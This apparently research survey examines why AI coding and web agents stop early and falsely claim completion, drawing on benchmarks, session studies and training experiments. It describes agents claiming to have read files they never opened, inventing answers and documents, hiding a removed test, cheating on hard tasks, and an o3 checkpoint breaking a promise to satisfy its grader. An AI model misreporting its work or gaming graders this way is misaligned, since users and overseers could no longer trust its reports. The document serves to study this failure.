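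The agent trained with a limit of five steps improved quickly and then got worse. When later tested with a limit of 30 steps, it often ended its attempts too early. The five-step limit had left it with no training examples in which continuing past the fifth step led to success. The limit also left less training data overall, which Shen and colleagues identify as another cause of the decline.

Part of the agent's tendency to declare success too early existed before training. When the untrained agent declared a task complete, the researchers asked it to reconsider. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. In one case, it had declared success because an address book displayed the right address, although the task was to change the address in the system.

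For their larger runs, Shen and colleagues used a judge, Gemma 3 27B, that agreed with WebArena's own evaluators 88.9% of the time. They compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. The agent with the 10-step limit took fewer and fewer steps, while the one with the 30-step limit drifted into aimless exploration. WebArena's evaluators, which had no part in the training, gave these success rates:

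| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 | 26.1% |

Training on an imperfect judge therefore improved real performance, and the agent that kept shortening its attempts did better than the one that wandered. All three runs used the same judge, so its errors alone cannot explain why the attempts differed in length. The comparison also does not show whether a worse judge would have led to earlier stopping. One failure does fit the pattern of false completion. An agent looking for a software project from 2022 found one from 2021, noted that it did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

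### Shorter attempts and fewer tests

A drop in the number of steps an agent takes is weak evidence that it is stopping prematurely, because agents also take fewer steps as they become more efficient. After Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on hidden tests, its median attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98, while the share of tasks it completed rose from 26.5% to 43.4%. Before training, its median failed attempt had passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. In one failure, it built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. On the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the trained model checked every requirement and still finished sooner.

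A reward can also encourage an agent to persist. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a formal verifier, with an extra audit that caught altered specifications and unproved assumptions. A partial proof scored at most 1 and a complete one at least 2, and an agent could submit repeatedly and keep its best score. On held-out Dafny tasks that required both code and proof, the largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a matching run with a pass/fail reward reached 71.0%. Neither study compared its check with a weaker one, so neither shows how much the quality of the check contributed.

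The amount of testing an agent does before submitting is more informative than the length of the attempt. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes three coding runs in which the average number of test executions per attempt fell by 44% to 57% between the first and second pass through the training data. The largest fall was from 2.83 to 1.21, even though the agent had checking tools and reminders to use them. The stopping inequality predicts less testing when a check gives little extra reward for finding faults. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes also needs fewer tests, and the study does not establish the cause because it ran each configuration only once.

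Over training, an agent can instead become less likely to give up without an edit and more likely to get stuck. *LEGO-RL* (2026) classified an agent's attempts at the same 500 coding tasks early and late in training on test results. Attempts that ended without any edit fell from 1.6% to 0.8%, while those that used up their budget repeating themselves rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The share of tasks solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%.

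The most suggestive comparison of tests with a judge is in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which describes two runs with the same 8-billion-parameter starting model and training method. In the run with tests, which used tasks from pymethods2test, the agent learned to take more turns, call more tools and correct itself more often. In the run with a language model as the judge, it learned to do less of all three. This would be expected if the judge accepted unfinished work, but the two runs used different tasks, and the second set may have needed less work. Late in training, about 80% of attempts in the first run timed out, compared with 18–36% in the second, so longer attempts were not always productive.

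### The comparison that is missing

Training studies of agentic verification do exist, so Gupta and Joshi's statement that they "do not yet exist" is too strong if taken literally. Shen and colleagues trained agents on an imperfect judge in 2025. *VeriCUA* compares two otherwise identical training runs, one rewarded by a judge that was only prompted and the other by a judge trained for the task, and checks the judges' verdicts against what the agent actually did. The trained judge wrongly rejected 4.6% of successes, compared with 10.0% for the prompted judge. The trained judge also agreed with the real outcomes more often, by 4.2 percentage points in the first half of the agent's training and 3.2 in the second.

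The omission is partly due to the survey's search, which covered work on verifier errors published up to September 2026. *VeriCUA* appeared in October, and Shen and colleagues presented their work as a study of how long agents should interact with websites. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Susceptibility varied widely between model families in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and EleutherAI, so results from Qwen may not predict what other models learn.

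None of the experiments described here varied how often a check accepts unfinished work, while keeping the agent, tasks and limits the same, and then measured when the agent stopped and what it claimed. The survey's statement therefore holds for them in this narrower form. *VeriCUA* comes closest to varying the check, but its comparison concerns the judges' accuracy, not the agent's decision to stop. In the twelve-module task, the missing experiment would train one copy of an agent on tests for all twelve modules and another on tests for five. It would then count how many modules each copy converts before stopping, and how often its final message says that the unconverted modules are done.

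## How often frontier agents stop early and claim success

Researchers have measured how often released agents leave work unfinished or falsely claim success, with results ranging from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what studies count as a false claim and whether they calculate the rate over all attempts or only the unfinished ones.

### Reports on files that agents never opened

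In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues released OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In two of them, the agent assesses security, once for a billing service and once for a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files each). In the others, it decides whether a payments program is ready for release (221 files), vets 240 mathematical proofs, or plans a software team's next round of work from 519 backlog documents. The agent must deliver a one-page brief and say how it scoped its review.

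Nothing in these tasks prevents the agent from finishing. Even the largest, a proof review of about 381,000 tokens, fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. Smyth and colleagues ran each of the eight commercial models in its developer's command-line program and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 reviews.

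To measure coverage, the benchmark's software searches the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as read if at least one such line reached the agent or a subagent doing part of its work. This standard is lenient, since the agents saw less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the reviews that touched every file. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review's report with the list of unread files. When it repeated each judgement eight times, its verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of cases.

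Agents left at least one file unread in 774 reviews (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those, did not mention it in 213 and claimed full coverage in 409. The last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, were misleading.

| Model | Left at least one file unread | Misleading, among those reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage, among those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
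| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 74% |

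The models' reports mislead in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, it always either disclosed the gap or claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually left out what it had skipped. Grok-4.6 would therefore rank far ahead of every other model if only explicit false claims were counted, but in the middle if all misleading reports were.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, but it had opened only 136 of them. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the text claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it.

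### What the unread files contained

Each task contains one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores and returns full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was partial. The proof review probably inflates the 76.8% figure, because agents admitted gaps more often there and its defects were hard to find.

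Agents can also make false claims about files they did read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in some attempts it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In those attempts, the model reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. OverclaimBench's headline rates concern only whether the agent opened the files, so they don't include such claims.

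### More reading through subagents

An agent that can split the work among subagents has less reason to leave files unread. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents or to do everything themselves, with 600 reviews under each instruction. Agents left 342 reviews incomplete when they worked alone and 195 when they used subagents, and the share of planted defects they reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6% with subagents.

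But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models. Fable 5's rate rose from 65% to 100%, although only 22 of its reviews with subagents were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. One possible reason, which they quote from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, is that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

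Across all 600 reviews, the share of misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% when the agent used subagents, because many more reviews were complete. When a review did have a gap, however, an agent with subagents was less likely to tell the user about it.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model, though Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading reports. An unread file also isn't always a fault, since an agent may have good reason to search for likely problems instead of opening every file. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to five demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. If the agents behaved better because they suspected a test, the rates in similar ordinary use could be higher.

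### Attempts that end just short of the target

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 17 models each attempted 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline. Checks on parts of each task add up to a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0.95 counts as solving it. Among the 660 unsolved attempts analyzed for how they ended, the agent ran out of time while still working in 518 and chose to stop in only 124.

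The researchers call 14 of those 124 exits "false finishes" because the agent stopped with a reward of at least 0.75 and time left. Kimi K2.7 Code ended one task with a reward of 0.92. Half of the 14 come from one legal task, where seven models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The agents could not see the checks that set most of the reward. Since the seven models stopped at nearly the same point, they may all have missed the same hidden requirement, which would make these endings honest mistakes.

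The 0.75 threshold also excludes the most serious cases. If an agent does a tenth of the work and announces success, the run does not count as a false finish, yet Kimi K2.6's voluntary exits had an average reward of only 0.11. The analysis uses rewards and does not classify closing messages, so agents may have admitted defeat in some of those low-reward exits and claimed to be done in others. The figure of 14 therefore counts near misses, and the number of premature declarations could be higher or lower.

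### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

Any claim to have completed an impossible task is false, so researchers do not have to judge how much work would have been enough. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on them. They define upward deception as a final report that makes a task look successful to the user when the trajectory shows that it failed. They used GPT-5 as the judge.

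| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | No mention of the problem | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | An answer from the other file, with no mention of the switch | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
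| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | No mention of the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one attempt, the agent searched for the dose of a medicine, printed "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the download tasks, agents often wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. In 45% of attempts where the file did not exist, they did this without any hint that the content was invented. GPT-5 also wrote such files, but it consistently labelled them as synthetic when the real one did not exist, so its rate was 0%. But when it only lacked a download tool, it failed to mention the problem in 72.5% of attempts.

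Agents failed to report problems in the first two kinds of task partly because many of the instructions required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention one. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the models' concealment rates fell from 87.5–95.0% to 47.5–72.5%. Explicitly telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still concealed the problem in 25 to 50% of attempts.

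These results show only what agents do when they cannot finish a task. OverclaimBench measures how often an agent stops early on a task it could have completed.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Both benchmarks put agents in situations that invite false reports. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looks for such reports in about 8,600 sessions of real work with coding agents. Some sessions came from staff at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and the rest came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share.

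A judge model, Claude Opus 5, looked for overselling, meaning messages from the agent that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the evidence supported. The definition includes claims that were false when made, even if the agent later corrected them, and claims to have verified something the agent never checked, even if it turned out to work. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production.

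| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure for severe cases, around 2%, applies to SWE-chat alone. Across both collections the rate is about 1%.

In a minor case, an agent listed a link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although it could not see the page without logging in. In a severe case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only empty answers. It then invented an answer to each question and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. In another session that Transluce describes, an agent said it had converted a set of integration tests. It acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but did not mention this in its summary.

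Transluce decided not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. Its figures therefore show how often agents oversold their work, but not how often they had stopped early.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically a premature claim of success. For example, an agent would say that a deployment had worked, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't.

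That percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one, and fewer if some contained several. The count also misses cases where developers didn't notice the false claim or fixed the problem without complaining. This is probably one reason Transluce found overselling in more than a third of the SWE-chat sessions, many of which Tang and colleagues also used.

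Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise is also no longer statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyse command-line and code-editor sessions separately. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in code editors), and command-line sessions became more common late in the period, which may explain part of the rise.

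Among episodes of all kinds whose resolution is visible in the record, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99% and after the developer objected in 91.49%.

### One researcher's attempts to keep agents working

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes in detail what happens when a user tries hard to prevent early stopping, which session data shows little about. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, had mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on very difficult projects that ran unsupervised for a long time. The post contains no counts, and Greenblatt expects these problems to be less common in ordinary software work under close supervision.

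On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when the omission was not obvious. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not.

In a case that closely resembles the twelve-module task, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the agent described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

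Greenblatt tried several remedies, each of which left a gap:

- Instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early had little effect, because the model often ignored them.
- An exit checklist made the agent review its work against the instructions. It helped somewhat, but the agent would fix a few problems and skip the remaining steps, so Greenblatt had to make it restart the list after every fix.
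- A reviewer subagent found missing work more reliably. The main agent sometimes responded with excuses, such as time constraints that did not exist.
- A stop hook, which intercepts the agent's attempt to end its work, let it exit only after it had printed a statement that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes it printed the statement when this was false.

A separate planning agent helped further by dividing the project into smaller tasks, checking the results and assigning any missing work. The full setup mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and the reviewers still accepted some exaggerated reports.

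Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window, since Opus 4.5 tended to stop as its 200,000-token window filled up. But Opus 4.6 tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens of its million-token window, so a lack of space cannot fully explain why the models stop early. The most thorough checklist did more harm than good for Opus 4.6, because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks.

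Opus 4.6 also cheated much more often than Opus 4.5, though it left fewer tasks badly incomplete. Much of the difference may come from a change in the tasks, because Greenblatt had begun giving agents more tasks that were very hard and that a program couldn't cleanly grade. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and was more confident of this for early stopping than for overselling.

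### Developers' own tests

Developers' figures from later in 2026 support part of that forecast. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) now include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

In one Anthropic evaluation, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which analysed Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

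Fable 5 misled the user in 75% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This needn't conflict with its result on the summary test, where the session contains the failures that an honest summary has to mention. In a file review, an unread file produces no error message, so the agent has to keep track of what it has not opened. A model may have learned to report failures it can see without learning to check for work it skipped.

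A model can be honest in one situation and not in another, and newer models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often complies when a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false. This finding concerns lying on instruction, which is separate from how an agent reports on its own work.

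OpenAI reported in 2025 that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure had reduced the model's false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that work, still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench and misled the user in 93.6% of them.

### Why the rates differ so much

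Suppose an agent attempts the twelve-module task 100 times. In 50 attempts it converts all twelve modules and says so. In the other 50 it stops after five modules, admitting this 10 times and claiming success 40 times. The rate of false success is 40% of all attempts, 80% of unfinished attempts, and 44% of the 90 claims of success. If users notice and object only 10 times, a study of complaints would find a rate of 10% of all attempts.

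Now suppose the task becomes easier, or the agent more capable, so that it leaves only 5 attempts unfinished and claims success in 4 of them. False success falls to 4% of all attempts but remains at 80% of unfinished ones. The share of all attempts matters most to a user who delegates many tasks. The share of unfinished attempts better indicates whether the agent has learned to admit failure, and Advani's study and OverclaimBench emphasise this kind of figure. OverclaimBench's 80.4% corresponds to 54.6% of all reviews, or 35.9% if only explicit false claims count.

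The measured rate depends on which sessions are sampled. Using the same judge and definition for both of its collections, Transluce found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in its own sessions. The users, projects and models all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the gap. Transluce also reports rates for individual Claude models in SWE-chat, from 17.4% for Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but warns against comparing them because developers gave different models different work. Those two figures also come from only 46 and 37 sessions.

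Definitions affect the rate even more. In the same SWE-chat sessions, it falls from 34.7% to 1.8% when only severe cases count. Rates also vary with the type of evidence. Researchers can confirm from a tool log that an agent never opened a file, but they often can't tell from a transcript of ordinary work whether it should have done more.

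## Whether weak checks cause what is seen in released models

Weak checks could have taught released agents to stop early and claim success. Outsiders cannot test this directly, because developers of the leading models don't publish their training checks in enough detail to compare the checks' errors with the models' behaviour. The evidence is indirect, and several other explanations fit much of it.

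### Graders that reward apparent success

OpenAI makes the most direct statement from a developer in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model. It writes that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" during reinforcement learning, because "successful attempts garner a high reward". Its example of a deceptive model is o3, which sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not.

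OpenAI says only that models may learn deception from how they are graded, and it names deceptive text in the pretraining data as another possible source. Smyth and colleagues read this more strongly, as attributing o3's false claims to its graders. OpenAI gives no figures for how often those graders accepted unfinished work, but it knows how it graded o3, so its statement carries some weight. The company later reduced such claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. That doesn't identify the cause, because rewarding admissions should make them more common whatever had made them rare.

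If graders caused the behaviour, agents should cut corners where a grader is least likely to notice. Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research fits this. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically hard to check with a program, and Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded leaving out parts that might visibly fail. The agents were also reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests that were almost certain to pass. Greenblatt suspects that failing tests were associated with low reward in training, but also that the models have poor judgement about testing.

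Work that is hard to check is often also hard to do, so these observations don't show whether the cause is a weak grader or a lack of skill. The same problem affects a METR finding, cited by Smyth and colleagues, that cheating is concentrated on METR's hardest tasks. A cleaner test would compare equally difficult parts of the work, only some of which were checked during training.

Research on human feedback shows that the mechanism is at least possible. Smyth and colleagues cite one study in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual, though they were not, and another in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without a matching gain in correctness. They suggest that training may penalize admissions of incomplete work for similar reasons, but did not test this.

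### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model that has learned what graders tend to reward might act on that knowledge in new situations, including ones where no check has made an error. Højmark and colleagues tested for this reward-seeking in checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3.

The researchers needed to change what the model believed about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not work, because the model could disbelieve it or recognise a test, so they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party rewards but not how AI models respond, so that the copies could not imitate an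 example.

The two parties had to want different things, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user.

Each copy then attempted a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
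|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one attempt, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader's tests would fail if it gave up. It then broke the promise without telling the user. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

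Both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below where it had started, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that this checkpoint was more honest to begin with. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its original rate. Being told that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, which would make sense if the model had already learned this.

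The method also works with preferences that have no moral content, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model's style grew on average, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The grader's influence grew less, and less consistently, on the programming exercises that the model did as an agent, which are closer to the tasks on which agents stop early.

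A further experiment links reward-seeking to a weak check. Outside researchers had trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed preferences shifted each model's coding style before and after this training. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The figures don't include a copy of either model trained on tests it couldn't edit, so reinforcement learning with a sound check might have produced part of the increase.

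The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run without the safety training that a released model receives. The tasks were mostly short, and the fine-tuning may have changed the model in unintended ways. The honesty tests measured whether the model would break a promise or falsify a report, not whether it would stop halfway through a job and call it finished.

Models closer to release do reason about graders. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports such reasoning in 48% of samples. In a transcript OpenAI published from a test about falsifying a survey, a model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Such remarks don't prove that the grader determined what the model did. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. In an experiment that did not concern claims of completion,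 suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Fu uses reward-seeking to explain why coding agents stopped once their own easy tests had passed. On other kinds of work, Fu saw agents guess what the user expected and deliver something barely adequate after very few steps. Fu says the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Forcing the agents to continue in a loop helped a lot, which suggests that they were able to do more.

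Fu's report doesn't identify the models or compare agents trained on different checks, and Fu writes that the cause is still unclear. An agent that mentions the likely tests may be acting on a belief about its grader, or justifying a habit of stopping that it acquired some other way. Fu also cites an OpenAI result that complicates the explanation. Over one reinforcement learning run, the share of samples in which a model said it was under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests.

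### Length penalties and context limits

Length penalties in training can also teach an agent to finish early. They are common for models that reason before answering. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one method that gives zero reward to any response over a set length and lowers the limit from round to round. Another increases the penalty the further a response runs past a threshold.

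*DLER* (2025) shows how much a length cut-off alone can affect training. Early in training, around half of the prompts earned no reward in any of 16 attempts, mainly because every attempt ran over the limit. The model therefore learned mostly from easy prompts that it could already answer briefly. It shortened its responses sharply at first and, in some runs, later lengthened them to use the available space. In another run, responses stayed at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. The experiments used single answers rather than agents' attempts, but a cut-off could favour short agent tasks in the same way.

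*LexiHorizon* (2026) identifies similar pressures on agents that search for information. A limited context can end an attempt before the agent answers, and a reward for the answer alone gives successful agents little incentive to keep exploring. Its training method therefore allows a longer context and adds a small bonus for tool calls only when the answer has earned some reward.

Greenblatt suggests that something like this happened to Opus 4.5, which often finished just before it ran out of context. If the training software could not compact the record (replace earlier parts with a summary so that the agent could continue), exceeding the limit may have meant failure. Greenblatt had no access to the training and offers this as a guess.

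Anthropic has tested remedies for early stopping near the context limit, which its engineers call "context anxiety". With Sonnet 4.5, compaction was not enough, but handing the job to a fresh agent with an empty context and notes on the work so far solved the problem. This suggests that the model stopped because it seemed close to its limit, but does not show how it acquired the habit. Anthropic described the behaviour as gone in Opus 4.5 in one account and largely gone in another. It persisted in Greenblatt's projects, perhaps because they were harder and used different software.

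Problems with context can also make attempts longer. In one training run in *T1* (2026), the agent failed 98.3% of the time when it tried to write a full summary, and it kept only a fragment of its history. It repeated finished work, and its average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30.

The unread files in OverclaimBench fit within the commercial models' context windows, so a nearby context limit cannot explain why the agents left them unread. Length penalties may still have trained those agents to be brief in general. But a length penalty explains only why an agent stops, not why it misreports the result, because an agent that stops after five of twelve modules saves the same effort whether it admits that seven remain or claims to have finished.

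### Training that never separated the work from the claim

An agent can learn to make false claims even if every reward in training is correct. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a game level learned to run to the right instead.

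Smyth and colleagues apply this to completion. If training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, a model that learned to claim completion would earn the same reward as one that learned to complete the task. The difference would appear only after release, on longer or more tedious work. On this account, an audit of the training attempts would find no false acceptances.

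That version is hard to reconcile with group-relative training. A group of attempts that all pass gives no training signal, so developers have good reason to choose tasks that the model sometimes fails. But a weaker version is possible even if the model often fails, because a check can grade the work perfectly and still ignore the final message.

Suppose such a check scores eight attempts. Two finish the task and say so, three fail but claim success, and three fail and admit it. Each finished attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. The five claims of success receive a combined advantage of about +1.7, while the three admissions receive about −1.7. Failed attempts score the same whether they claim success or admit failure, so the scoring does not favour honesty among them. Every rewarded attempt ends with a claim of success, and a model that generalises too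 broadly could learn to end all its attempts that way.

This calculation gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength, which depends on how well the model distinguishes finished from unfinished work during training. It also shows that a better test suite might not be enough to make reports honest, because the suite in the example is already perfect, yet the model is never rewarded for admitting failure.

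### Agents that cannot judge their own progress

An agent may also claim success because it fails to detect that its work is incomplete. Anthropic's engineers found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator agent was initially lenient too, and would identify a real problem, decide it was minor, and approve the work. The evaluator had not done the work, so defending its own claims cannot explain its leniency. The engineers found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

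Some errors in OverclaimBench also look like failures of checking. When models restated a faulty proof in its correct form and approved it, they may have recognised a familiar argument without examining the version they were given. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

Poor judgement is a less convincing explanation when an agent never opened some of the files, because its own record shows which ones it read. If poor judgement were the cause, more capable models should also mislead users less often, but Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports among incomplete reviews within either the Claude or the GPT family.

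That finding is evidence against a simple lack of skill as the explanation, but it rests on only three models per family, and the rates are unstable. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews in the main evaluation and in 75% when Smyth and colleagues told it to work alone. It had not used subagents in the main evaluation either, so the instruction changed little about how it worked. Variation of that size could hide a moderate benefit from capability. General capability may also be a poor measure of how well a model keeps track of its own work.

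Opus 4.5 readily said no when Greenblatt asked whether it had finished, so it had access to that information, though perhaps it wasn't using it when it wrote the report. The question may also prompt the answer, since Greenblatt notes that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one. A fair test would ask the same question after finished work and count how often the model wrongly says no.

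### Retraining with one thing changed

Most of these explanations can be true at once. In the stopping inequality, a weak check reduces what the agent gains from further work, while length penalties and cut-offs increase what it loses by continuing. An agent trained with a weak check may learn to seek reward, which could lead it to declare success prematurely on tasks unlike those in training. An agent that judges its progress poorly will also make more false claims under any reward. The weak-check explanation conflicts with the strict version of goal misgeneralisation on any given training task, because the first requires that unfinished work earned reward there and the second requires that unfinished work never arose. However, each could be true of different tasks.

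Training two copies of a model that differ only in the completion check, then testing both on new tasks, would show how much the check contributes to premature declarations of success. Making further changes in the twelve-module task, one at a time, would test the other explanations.

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The check rewarded unfinished work | Test all twelve modules instead of five | The agent finishes more of its work on new tasks |
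| The agent acts on beliefs about the grader | After training, use synthetic documents to change what it believes the tests cover | It stops where it believes the tests stop |
| Length penalties or cut-offs taught it to finish early | Remove the penalties and raise the limits | It works for longer even when the tests cover five modules |
| Easy training tasks never separated work from claims | Keep the tests complete, but train one copy on short tasks and another on short and long ones | Only the first copy declares success early on new long tasks |
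| The agent cannot judge its progress | Show it an accurate list of unconverted modules before it reports | Its false claims largely disappear |

The last test needs a control, because an agent might take the list as a sign that someone is checking. A second group of agents could receive an equally official list of all twelve modules that doesn't say which ones remain.

Changing the check also changes how much the model learns. Fewer attempts pass twelve sets of tests than five, so more groups of attempts fail entirely and provide no training signal. The copy trained with the stricter tests could end up less skilled and leave work unfinished for that reason. Researchers would need to compare copies that are equally good at converting a single module, and repeat each run several times.

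## What stronger verifiers and held-out checks change

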